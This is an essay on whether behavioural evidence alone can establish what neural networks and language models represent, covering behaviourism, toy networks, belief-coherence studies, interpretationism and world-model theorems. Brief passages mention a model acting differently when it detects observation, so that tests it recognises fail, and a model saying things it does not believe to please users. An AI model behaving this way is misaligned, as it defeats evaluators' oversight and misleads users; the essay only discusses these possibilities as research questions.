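# Can behaviour alone show what a system represents? Reading content from the inside of connectionist networks

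## Representations, behaviour and connectionist networks

In cognitive science, a representation is an internal state of a system that stands for something, and can do so correctly or incorrectly. Researchers use representations to explain how people, animals and machines perform tasks. On the usual account, for example, a rat finds its way back to food because patterns of activity in its brain stand for places. It can be hard to decide whether the evidence shows that a system represents something, even when researchers agree on the observations. Psychologists who agree about how infants respond in experiments still disagree over whether infants represent other people's beliefs or only track their behaviour.

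Much of the evidence about what a system represents comes from its behaviour. A researcher presents a stimulus, records the response, and infers what the animal or person must have represented. This inference is behaviourist if it rests solely on outward responses. In an artificial neural network, a researcher can also record the state of every part and try to work out what those states stand for.

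Looking inside a network does not by itself settle what it represents, partly because "representation" has a weaker sense in machine learning than in philosophy. Engineers apply the word to almost any internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform an operation. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) accept that use until someone draws a philosophical conclusion from it. Their example is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues (2024), who found that larger and better models are more alike in which inputs they encode as similar, and suggested that the models converge because they all approximate one underlying reality. Landau and Keren reply that this convergence does not establish what any of the models represents. To establish that, a researcher would have to identify the particular states that carry content, explain how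 they contribute to success and failure at a task, and account for their causal role inside the model.

### Vehicle, content and error

A car's fuel gauge illustrates the difference between a representation's vehicle and its content. A float in the tank rises and falls with the fuel, which changes the current in a wire and turns a needle on the dashboard. When the needle points to the halfway mark, its position is the vehicle, the physical state that carries the content. The content is what the representation is about, in this case that the tank is half full. The two can vary separately, though people confuse them because they look at the needle to learn about the tank. A digital display could carry the same content with a different vehicle, and a needle at the same angle on the next dial might represent an engine temperature of 90°C. In a brain or a network, the vehicle is typically a pattern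 of activity.

If a fuel gauge's needle sticks at halfway while the car burns the rest of its fuel, the gauge still represents the tank as half full when it is empty. This is misrepresentation, in which a state has a content that does not fit the thing it is applied to. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) includes the possibility of misrepresentation among its conditions on representation, and Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, counts it among the constraints theorists widely accept.

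The constraint that a representation must be able to be wrong rules out a toy theory that Martínez considers, which nobody holds, on which a representation is about whatever causes it. A red wall in ordinary light and a white wall under a hidden red bulb might cause the same internal state. On this theory, that state would mean "a red wall, or a white wall under a red bulb", which is true in both cases, so nobody could ever be wrong about the colour of a wall. A gauge needle stuck at half full would likewise mean "half full, or stuck", and it would be right. So a correlation between an internal state and something outside, however reliable, is not enough to make the state a representation of that thing.

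Something has to single out the fuel level from everything else that affects a fuel gauge's needle. Ryder (2009) points out in *Problems of representation II* that the needle is also affected by the current in the lead wire and the slope the car is standing on. The gauge represents the fuel, and not the current or the slope, because its designer gave it the job of indicating fuel. Nobody assigned jobs to the individual states of a brain or a trained network, and philosophers disagree about what fixes their content.

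Resemblance explains representation no better than correlation does. Ryder's companion chapter, *Problems of representation I* (2009), describes a city dweller who hates the downtown skyline and trims a hedge until it exactly blocks out the buildings. The hedge now has the skyline's outline, but it is far from obvious that it represents the skyline. If somebody starts using the outline to choose the tallest building for an outing, it becomes more plausible that the hedge is a kind of map. Similarly, the number of rings in a tree tracks its age, and a forester can use that, but, as Martínez observes, nothing in the tree uses the rings.

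We lack a reason to call the hedge and the tree rings representations at all. Martínez calls the question of whether something is a representation the status question, and separates it from the content question, which asks what a given representation is about. A claim that a system represents X answers both questions, and evidence for one answer may give little support to the other. X can also be more than one sort of thing. Researchers who study neural networks tend to speak of "features", and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), following the philosopher David Chalmers, warns that this word obscures whether a state is supposed to stand for an object, a property or a relation. The fuel gauge's content, that the tank is half full, can be true or false on its own. The concept *dog* has only dogs, or the property of being a dog, as its content, and becomes true or false of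 something when a thinker applies it.

### Three claims called behaviourism

In 1913 the behaviourist John B. Watson proposed that psychologists give up introspection, whose results different laboratories could not reproduce, and study how organisms respond to stimuli. B. F. Skinner later extended the ban to inner physiological processes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, he objected that such processes were irrelevant to predicting and controlling behaviour, not that they did not exist. Other behaviourists were less strict. Edward Tolman held that a rat's brain turns stimuli into a tentative map of its surroundings, which determines the rat's response. Clark Hull added internal variables to the stimulus-response scheme, so that the response depended on both the stimulus and the state of the organism. Representations, if there are any, belong among those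 internal variables.

The name now covers at least three claims that matter for judging what a system represents, and they are very unequal in strength.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* quotes Wilfrid Sellars, for whom a behaviourist in the loose sense is someone who insists on confirming "hypotheses about psychological events in terms of behavioral criteria". If a person would behave the same way whether or not they believed it was raining, an observer has no ground for attributing one belief rather than the other. The encyclopedia finds nothing exciting in this, and some demand for behavioural evidence does seem unavoidable. But it is easy to move from the claim that a psychological hypothesis must be tested against behaviour to the stronger claim that only behaviour is good evidence for it, and behaviourist inference needs the stronger claim. Someone who accepts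 the first claim can still think that recordings from inside a system should change our conclusion about what it represents.

Analytical behaviourism, most associated with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, is a claim about what mental terms mean. On this view, saying that a woman believes she has a dental appointment at two describes how she tends to behave, for instance that she will turn up at two, rather than any particular state inside her. The translation into behaviour is hard to complete because she will turn up only if she also wants to keep the appointment, and "wants" is another mental term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that analytical behaviourists may have to paraphrase many mental terms together instead of one at a time. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, regards a different objection as the most telling. People ordinarily suppose that Brad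 behaves jealously because he feels jealous, but if feeling jealous is just the tendency to behave jealously, it cannot cause that behaviour, since nothing causes itself. This objection matters to anyone who hopes to explain what a system does by what it represents, because the explanation requires the representation to be something other than the behaviour.

The remaining claim is interpretationism, whose best-known defender is Daniel Dennett. It holds that there are no facts about content beyond what the best interpretation of a system's behaviour gives. An interpretationist need not translate mental words into behavioural ones, and can accept that brains and networks have complex internal structure, but denies that this structure could show the best interpretation of the behaviour to be wrong about content.

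One can accept the claim about evidence and reject the other two. A doctor may diagnose measles from symptoms alone without thinking that measles is nothing but symptoms, and will change the diagnosis if a blood test contradicts it. Someone who treats behaviour only as evidence can accept that a behaviourist inference may be mistaken in the same way. Analytical behaviourists and interpretationists must deny that it could still be mistaken once it accounts for all the actual and possible behaviour.

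### How a connectionist network works

Connectionism studies cognition using networks of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the first such networks in 1943. The approach flourished in psychology in the 1980s, and today's large language models are networks of the same general kind.

A unit is something that holds a number, its activation. Connections run from unit to unit, and each has a weight, a number that sets how strongly activity at one end pushes the other end up or, if the weight is negative, down. To find the activation $h_j$ of a unit, multiply each incoming activation $x_i$ by the weight $w_{ji}$ on its connection, add the products together, add a constant $b_j$ known as the bias, and pass the total through a fixed function $f$:

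$$h_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i + b_j\Big)$$

In the simplest networks, $f$ leaves the total unchanged. More often it is a nonlinear function, such as one that squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. An experimenter sets the activations of the input units, and the activations of the output units are the network's response. Units between the inputs and outputs are called hidden units.

Most networks get their weights by learning from examples. The simplest case has one input joined to one output by a single weight, with no bias or nonlinearity. If the weight is 0.2 and the input is 1, the output is 0.2. If the correct output is 1, the squared error is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Its slope with respect to the weight is 2 × (0.2 − 1) = −1.6, so raising the weight will lower the error. The learning rule moves the weight a small step against the slope, here a tenth of the slope's size, from 0.2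 to 0.36. The squared error falls to about 0.41, and repeating the process brings it close to zero. A large network applies the same rule to all its weights at once. Backpropagation, the method for calculating the slope for weights deep inside the network, made it practical to train hidden units.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens this training to operant shaping, Skinner's procedure of rewarding an animal for closer and closer approximations to a desired act. The two are alike in that the error depends only on the network's outputs, and training sets no targets for the hidden units. But the likeness concerns only how a network comes to behave as it does. A network that has learned in this behaviourist way may still have internal states with content.

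To describe those states, researchers list the activations of a group of units at one moment. The list is an activation pattern, and mathematically it is a vector. Two hidden units with activations 0.9 and 0.2 give the pattern (0.9, 0.2), which one can plot as a point on a sheet of graph paper. Three units need a third dimension, and a thousand units need a thousand. The space of all possible patterns, with one dimension for each unit, is the activation space. The ordinary straight-line or Euclidean distance between two patterns $a$ and $b$ is

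$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$$

For instance, the points (0.9, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.6) differ by 0.3 and −0.4. The squares of these differences add up to 0.25, so the distance between the points is 0.5.

### The four-animal network

A network small enough to check by hand makes the disputes about content easier to follow. The four-animal network has four input units (one each for robin, canary, salmon and trout), two hidden units, and two output units, "bird" and "fish". Exactly one input unit is on (activation 1) at a time, and the others are off (activation 0). The weights are set by hand, the biases are zero, and $f$ leaves each total unchanged.

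In version A, the first hidden unit has weights of 1 from robin and canary and 0 from salmon and trout. The second has the reverse. The "bird" output copies the first hidden unit, and the "fish" output copies the second.

When the canary input is on, the input pattern is (0, 1, 0, 0). The first hidden unit receives 1×0 + 1×1 + 0×0 + 0×0 = 1. The second receives 0×0 + 0×1 + 1×0 + 1×0 = 0. The hidden pattern is (1, 0), the "bird" output is 1 and the "fish" output is 0.

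| Animal | Input pattern | Hidden pattern | "Bird" output | "Fish" output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Canary | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Salmon | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Trout | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Suppose someone claims that version A represents birds, and that the hidden pattern (1, 0) is the vehicle. The network's responses support the claim, since the "bird" output comes on for both birds and for neither fish. So do recordings from individual units, which show that the first hidden unit is active for the robin and the canary and for no other input. The distances between hidden patterns are also evidence. The patterns for robin and canary are at distance 0 from each other, while each is √2, or about 1.41, from the pattern for either fish. A fourth kind of evidence comes from intervention, which means changing an internal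 state directly to see how this affects later processing and output. If an experimenter leaves the robin input on but forces the hidden units to (0, 1), the "bird" output goes off and the "fish" output comes on.

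## What responses to stimuli can show

Version A's responses are the easiest evidence to collect about it. An experimenter switches on an input and reads the outputs, and much the same procedure works on an infant, a crow or a commercial language model whose owner keeps the weights secret. Starting with behaviour also makes sense in principle, because we credit a system with representations in order to explain what it does. How much behaviour can show in practice depends on the test.

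### From discrimination to transfer

In a discrimination test, the experimenter checks whether a system responds differently to things that are X and things that are not. Success shows that some difference between the two groups affects the response, but not which one. Version A separates the robin and the canary from the salmon and the trout. Robins and canaries also have feathers, fly and live out of water, and the network would give the same answers if it represented any of these properties. It could even be storing a separate answer for each of the four names.

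In the early 1900s, a horse called Hans was famous in Berlin for answering arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. He usually got them right. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans mostly failed when the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of sight. Hans was relying on a cue that questioners gave without knowing it. They tensed slightly as they counted the taps and relaxed when he reached the right number, and he stopped tapping when he saw them relax.

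Testing a system on new stimuli removes some rival explanations. A list of memorised answers has no entry for a new item, so success on new items is evidence against memorisation. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use this reasoning against the claim that language models merely memorise. They cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 = 2. Early in training, the network got all its practice sums right but did badly on held-back sums. After 10,000 passes through the practice sums, it did well on both. They also cite Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, which learned to continue them with legal moves. The experimenters left out all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and the trained network played just as well in those games as in the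 others. It cannot have been recalling whole games, though it might still have relied on many local rules about which moves can follow which, without keeping track of the board.

A new stimulus is useful only if the rival explanations predict different responses to it. A penguin would distinguish a network that responds to birds from one that responds to things that fly, but a sparrow would not, because both networks would respond to it. The horse Clever Hans could answer sums he had never been given, because a new sum came with the same cue as an old one. Pfungst exposed the cue by testing Hans when it no longer matched the right answer.

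Transfer to a new task is a more demanding test, because the system has to use what it learned for one purpose for another. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a test of this kind for foundation models, which are large networks that developers train on one broad prediction task and then adapt to others. A network that has learned to predict the orbits of planets may have learned Newtonian mechanics, or only something that happens to give good predictions. To find out which, experimenters repeatedly fit the network to small artificial datasets, each consistent with the world model they are testing for, and study how it extrapolates. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to arrive at certain functions, and a network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should be biased towards functions that are consistent with it.

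The same idea applies to Othello, where two different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. An experimenter could teach the network a new label for a few positions, then check whether it gives both sequences the same label. A network that keeps track of the board should give them the same label, but there is no reason to expect this from one that relies on local rules about moves.

Transfer tests can mislead whether the network passes or fails. The extra training may itself teach the network what the experimenters hoped to find there already, which is a good reason to keep the datasets small. Failure may only mean that the network could not apply what it had learned, like a student who knows Newton's laws but gets stuck on an unfamiliar exercise. Hans passed an informal transfer test, since he could tap out dates and spell words as well as add, but he could use the same trick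 for all these tasks because each ended with a person waiting for him to stop.

### Sixteen answers from one belief

Someone who believes that a patient probably has kidney disease will say so, recommend a test, and accept a bet on the result at good enough odds. These responses fit together because they come from the same belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for such coherence in nine language models on three tasks: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in transcripts of Werewolf (a party game in which players have hidden roles), and predicting which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher average. For each task, they asked each model sixteen questions about each of 500 cases. Three questions were about how likely the event was, with one answered as a number and two on five-point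 scales. The other thirteen required a decision.

Smolin and Wilder then tried to account for all sixteen answers with a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. Without restrictions this would be an empty exercise, because one real number with enough decimal places can encode any set of answers. So they required the probability of taking each action to rise steadily with $z$:

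$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

Here $a_j = 1$ means the model takes action $j$. The logit of a probability $p$ is $\log(p/(1-p))$, which maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. The constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ set the point at which the model switches from declining to acting and how sharply it switches. Smolin and Wilder estimated these constants on one group of cases. They then inferred $z$ from some of the model's answers on new cases and used it to predict the others.

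For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive success of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable.

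The thirteen decisions included the same choice in three equivalent wordings. In one, the model was to act if the probability was above a third. In another, missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm. In the third, the model was offered a bet that would win two points or lose one. Weaker models often needed a higher $z$ to take the bet than to act under the other wordings. In the strongest models these differences largely disappeared. Smolin and Wilder could predict a strong model's decisions even in a wording and a subject they had not used to fit the constants.

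These results make it hard to argue that a capable model improvises each answer separately, but they are less informative about what the common factor is. In the kidney cases, a number that tracked how ill the patient seemed in general would also push all sixteen answers in the same direction. Testing for this would require patients who seem very ill but have healthy kidneys. Smolin and Wilder estimate $z$ from a model's outputs alone, and they grant that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that language models have beliefs.

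### Dennett and Quine on interpretation

Dennett would say that such a sceptic is asking for too much. In his intentional stance, we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. If this method predicts the system's behaviour reliably and over a wide range, then in Dennett's view the system is a believer in the full sense of the word.

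In *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagines a Martian who can chart the physical course of human affairs and an Earthling who predicts what people will do from their beliefs and desires. The Earthling's success would look like a miracle to a Martian who lacked the intentional strategy. The Earthling relies on a real pattern in people's behaviour, which one can miss even while knowing all the physics. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which help us predict how objects will move although nobody could cut an object open and find one. He reports that some philosophers criticise the comparison because they think centres of gravity are obviously fictions, and others because they think centres of gravity are obviously real.

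If Dennett is right, to have a belief is just to be predictable in the way Smolin and Wilder found, over a wide enough range of behaviour. Their study covers a narrow range, of one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether the behaviour of language models in general is organised enough to count as having beliefs. Interpretationists define beliefs and desires together, taking a system's desires to be the goals its actions promote and its beliefs to be what would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. Coding agents seem to fit this description, since they break a job into steps, write code, run tests, and change the plan when it fails.

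A small change to a prompt can make a language model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two possible replies but leave the question open. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. The other is that the model has a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it does not believe.

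Smolin and Wilder have some evidence on the idea of separate agents. They had two models reason about each case five separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Typically about half of the variation in the answers on a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. So different runs of one model come to hold partly different beliefs, although evidence from one run usually still helped to predict another. The idea that models say what they do not believe is harder to test, because an interpreter who is free to adjust the desires they attribute to a model can reconcile almost any answer with almost any belief.

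Quine drew a more sceptical conclusion from a similar starting point. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) argues that we learn language from what we can observe of one another, so linguistic meaning can only be a matter of people's "dispositions to respond overtly to socially observable stimulations". He imagines a linguist translating an unknown language without an interpreter, using only the stimuli that reach the speakers and their responses. The speakers assent to "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit is present, and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But they would assent on exactly the same occasions if the word applied to brief stages of a rabbit's life, or to attached rabbit parts. Quine observes that the linguist, in choosing whole rabbits, assumes the speakers are like us in having a short word for rabbits and none for their stages or parts.

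Pointing twice and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that one would not help, because the linguist would first have to translate "same", and could make any of the candidate translations fit by translating that word differently. A penguin can help the linguist test whether a word means "bird" or "flier", but no stimulus can present a rabbit without also presenting rabbit parts.

Quine concluded that translation is indeterminate, meaning that there is no fact about which translation is correct, not merely that the fact is hard to find (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*). Dolan (1967) objected that the doctrine does not follow from Quine's supporting analysis. It does follow if meaning consists only of dispositions to respond. If those dispositions are only evidence of meaning, the rabbit case may instead show that there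 are facts about meaning that behaviour cannot reveal. Looking inside the speaker might not reveal them either, since a nerve cell that responds to rabbits responds just as well to attached rabbit parts.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Behaviour can reveal a great deal about a system's beliefs about how likely things are, because different beliefs of this kind lead to different choices. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent determine an approximate model of its environment. This world model is a set of estimates of the environment's transition probabilities, which are the probabilities that a given action, taken in a given state, leads to a particular next state.

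The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from any other, constant transition probabilities, and at least two available actions. The agent can see which state it is in, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Its goals can consist of several sub-goals that it must achieve in order, or offer a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is the agent's failure rate, which is 0 for a perfect agent. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's internal workings.

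To see how their algorithm works, suppose that a robot knows a heavy door which opens on 70% of pushes, and that we want to discover this figure from the robot's choices. We set the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can push now, and afterwards get through the door at most $k$ times in ten attempts. Or it can wait now, and afterwards get through more than $k$ times in ten attempts. The robot has no influence over how many attempts succeed, so the best it can do is to choose the likelier option, and its first move shows which one it has chosen. When $k$ is small it should wait, because more than $k$ successes are very likely. As $k$ rises, it should eventually switch to pushing. The binomial distribution gives the probabilities:

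| $k$ | At most $k$ successes | More than $k$ successes | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | wait |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.998 | wait |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.989 | wait |
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.953 | wait |
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | wait |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | wait |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | push |

The algorithm raises $k$ from 1 until the robot first chooses to push, which a perfect robot does at $k = 7$. It then subtracts 0.5 from $k$ and divides by the number of attempts, which gives 6.5/10 = 0.65, close to the true 0.7. We learn roughly how often the door opens from seven first moves, without ever seeing the robot try the door.

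Richens and colleagues prove that the error of such an estimate cannot exceed a certain bound. If $p$ is the true transition probability and $\hat p$ is the estimate, then

$$|\hat p - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)\,(n-1)}}$$

In this formula $n$ is the depth of the goal. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, because the first move is one sub-goal and every attempt adds two more, reaching the door and pushing it, and then getting the required result. For a perfect robot the bound is about 0.14, and with a hundred attempts it would be about 0.05. (The proof of the bound divides the switching point by the number of attempts without subtracting the half, which in this example gives exactly 0.7.)

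An imperfect robot's choices reveal slightly less. If its failure rate is below 0.38, it must still switch at 7, because any other choice would reduce its performance too much. If its failure rate is 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.75, and the bound widens to about 0.20. The relative error can be very large for rare events, because even a fairly capable agent has little need to learn about them.

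The theorem depends on the agent planning ahead. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is only good at goals it must achieve on the next step, its choices place no limits on the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work.

They tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, on agents trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of experience. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem assumes does not happen, so the method seems to tolerate more incompetence than the proof allows. These agents made their choices by consulting an explicit model of the environment, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a model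 from agents that have one, but provides little evidence about other agents.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. The experimenter now looks for the value of $k$ at which pushing becomes the more probable first move. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent with a failure rate of one half could toss a coin between the two options for every $k$, and the experimenter would learn nothing from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker, with a bound of about 0.32 instead of 0.14 for a perfect agent and ten attempts at the door. For agents that do not choose at random, Cifuentes shows that much simpler goals are enough, each a choice between two sequences.

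The extension also covers agents that cannot see which state they are in, even if every state looks the same to them, which Cifuentes admits is somewhat counterintuitive. Such an agent can achieve these goals by making the right first move and then wandering at random until it eventually reaches the door and pushes. Because the goals concern the real states of the environment, the agent may achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent could observe, it could achieve them perfectly without knowing the underlying probabilities. The theorem might also be false if agents were penalised for taking too long.

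### Whether the agent represents what we recover

Richens and colleagues say that general agents "contain" world models, which seems right in the loose sense of representation common in machine learning. They are careful not to claim much more. They have shown that the agent's choices encode a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan or for anything else.

An agent could consist entirely of a table that lists the right action for every goal and every history. Its entries for the door are six waits followed by a push. An experimenter can compare these seven entries and work out that the door's probability is 0.65, but the agent only ever looks up one entry at a time. A robot that stored the number 0.7 and calculated every choice from it would behave identically. Yet if the stored number changed to 0.4, all the robot's choices about the door would shift together, as if the door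 had become heavier. We could then say that the robot misrepresented the door, whereas an error in the table would just be one wrong entry.

This matters because a representation must be able to be wrong, but the theorem is about the environment's true probabilities. Richens and colleagues offer a version for mistaken agents. If we assume that an agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, the algorithm recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. But this assumption presupposes that the agent has a model. So an agent doesn't necessarily represent a model that can be recovered from its behaviour.

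The theorem implies that a capable agent's internal states carry information about how its environment works, because its choices carry that information and depend on those states. Researchers often look for such information with a probe, a separate and usually simple model that they train to recover some variable from activation patterns. If a probe finds none in an agent that is good at long sequences of sub-goals, the probe has probably failed to detect it.

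### Behaviour as a guide to what is inside

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that internal methods are too fragile to lead the search for mental states in language models. Researchers who look for beliefs typically list the properties a belief should have, such as being generally true, fitting in with other beliefs and guiding action, and then try to find an internal state that has them. One probe, trained only on affirmative statements, learned to distinguish true statements from false ones by a model's activations. It failed on statements with a negation, so it had evidently learned something other than truth. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that later researchers have overcome many such problems. But they point out that even a more reliable probe might be responding to what experts widely believe, since experts also widely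 believe most of the statements that researchers label as true.

Friedman and Duede worry mainly that probes cannot distinguish belief from similar states, such as acceptance. During a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent, and act accordingly, without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while what we accept depends on what is at stake. A probe that separates true from false statements could pick up either state. To tell them apart, they recommend varying the evidence and the stakes and observing what the system does. For a language model, they would also vary the prompts, available tools, earlier conversation and training.

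They take an example from research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects in the dark through disturbances in their own electric fields. When two of these fish meet, they adjust their fields to avoid interfering with each other. Scientists first studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only after observing how the fish catch prey that signals covering the whole body are mainly used for communication, and that prey produce signals covering a much smaller area. When the scientists applied these smaller signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

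The example supports Friedman and Duede's claim that behaviour should guide research into mechanisms, because the scientists had been using the wrong stimuli. It does not suggest that internal evidence is less important, since they eventually found a mechanism inside the fish. The difference between belief and acceptance does not favour behaviour alone either, because researchers can record a model's activations while they vary the evidence and the stakes. Goldstein and Levinstein lean towards internal evidence for language models, arguing that we have less behavioural evidence about them than about humans but perfect access to their insides. Friedman and Duede themselves raise another difficulty for behavioural tests: a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. Adding more tests would not help if the model recognised them all as tests.

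## How a stimulus is taken and what response is produced

Every response depends on two processes, interpretation and production. In interpretation, a stimulus puts the system into an internal state that has content, and in production, the system generates an outward response from that state. A language model may, for example, recognise a test and answer differently because of it, without its answers revealing that it recognised the test. Someone who makes a behaviourist inference sees only the stimulus and the response, and uses the response to assign content to the state in between. One general argument against this is that it fails to separate interpretation from production.

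### The collapse argument

Suppose that a stimulus $s$ puts a system in the internal state $I(s)$, and that the system then produces the response $P(I(s))$. An outside observer sees only what $I$ and $P$ do together. If responses are the criterion of content, a system takes two stimuli in the same way exactly when it responds to them in the same way:

$$I(s_1) = I(s_2) \iff P(I(s_1)) = P(I(s_2))$$

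The equals sign on the left means that the two states have the same content.

A guest might hear "You're early" as a welcome at one party and as a reproach at another, but give both hosts the same polite smile. By this criterion, the guest took the two remarks in the same way, because it rules out differences in interpretation that never affect the response. It also treats every mistake in producing a response as a misinterpretation. If a passenger sees that the turning is on the right but says "left" by mistake, then by this criterion the passenger must have taken the turning to be on the left.

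According to this argument, responses cannot be the criterion of content because such hidden differences and slips occur. A defender of the criterion has to deny that they occur or find further responses that reveal them. For example, the guest might complain about the second host on the way home, and the passenger might point to the right while saying "left". The argument therefore requires cases in which further responses are less likely to reveal a mismatch between interpretation and production.

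A fault in version A of the four-animal network could produce a slip. Suppose the fault crosses the connections to the outputs, so that the "fish" output copies the first hidden unit and the "bird" output copies the second. The robin input still produces the hidden pattern (1, 0), but the "fish" output now comes on. The criterion implies that the network has begun to take robins for fish. It seems at least as natural to say that it takes them as it did before and gives the wrong answer.

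### Chomsky, Downes and Putnam

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a person's knowledge of their language, from performance, their use of it. People make false starts and change their plans mid-sentence, so a recording of their speech does not directly reflect what they know. Chomsky accepted that people's use of language and their dispositions to respond "may provide evidence as to the nature of this mental reality", but said they could not be the subject matter of linguistics.

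The distinction between competence and performance differs from the one between interpretation and production, because speaking and understanding both draw on the same knowledge. A listener may know the rules of English and still get lost in "The man the dog the boy kicked bit shouted". Chomsky would call this a failure of performance, since he counts memory limits among the things that keep people from using their knowledge perfectly. But it is a failure to interpret the sentence, and it happens before the listener produces anything.

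Downes (2009), in *The Network Phenomenon*, a text dating from 1990, defends connectionism by separating representation from output. The philosopher Jerrold Katz had objected that if a network contains only associations of various strengths, nothing in it distinguishes ideas that are alike in meaning from ideas that merely go together, such as ham and eggs. Jerry Fodor had similarly worried that if a network links "John" to both "is going to the store" and "Mary", nothing marks only the first link as a sentence. Downes replies that forming sentences is "a behavioural or output process", while representation is a cognitive one, so the network need not store its representations as pieces of sentences. He offers this only as a hypothesis, and he is arguing against people who think representations are like sentences, not against behaviourists. If he is right, though, the sentences a system produces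 may be a poor guide to the form of its representations.

Putnam's *Brains and Behavior* (1965) comes closer to the collapse argument. Putnam argues against analytical behaviourism, starting with the names of diseases. Once doctors knew that a virus caused polio, they decided that some patients with all the symptoms had never had the disease. We think the doctors who first suspected a virus were right, but they would have been wrong if "polio" had simply meant the symptoms, because some people with the symptoms had no virus. Putnam concludes that the word always referred to whatever normally causes the symptoms. He thinks "pain" similarly refers to what normally causes people to wince and groan, and that "causes are not logical constructions out of their effects". The collapse argument applies the same reasoning to interpretations, which are among the causes of responses.

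To separate pain completely from the behaviour it causes, Putnam imagines a community of "super-spartans" who have trained themselves to suppress every wince and scream, though they still calmly admit to being in pain. A behaviourist might point out that their children cry, so Putnam supposes that after millions of years the children are born sharing the adults' language and ideals. He then imagines "X-worlders", who suppress even talk of pain and pretend not to know the word. An X-worlder may think that the pain is unbearable and that screaming would disgrace the family, while behaving exactly like someone who has never felt pain.

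Putnam argues that we could test whether X-worlders feel pain, though not by overt behaviour alone. Suppose we discovered that human brains emit waves which a simple scheme decodes into unspoken thoughts, and that the same scheme works on X-worlders. A spike of electrical activity could have almost any cause, but waves are unlikely to decode into coherent English by accident. Putnam accepts that we might later have good reason to doubt this evidence, for example if we found a second kind of wave that decoded into jokes about how the first kind had fooled us.

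The X-worlder's thought that the pain is unbearable is a hidden representation, even if the pain itself represents nothing, because the thought has content and, like the pain, never produces a response. A more serious weakness of the example is that the X-worlders are imaginary, so a behaviourist who finds the story absurd can reject it more easily than a real case.

### The boy who said "fis"

According to the Psychology Wiki, Jean Berko and Roger Brown reported in 1960 that a boy learning to speak called his inflatable plastic fish a "fis". When adults asked him, "Is this your fis?", he said no. When they asked whether it was his fish, he said, "Yes, my fis." A listener judging by his pronunciation would have concluded that he did not distinguish "s" from "sh", but he could hear the difference and apparently could not yet produce it.

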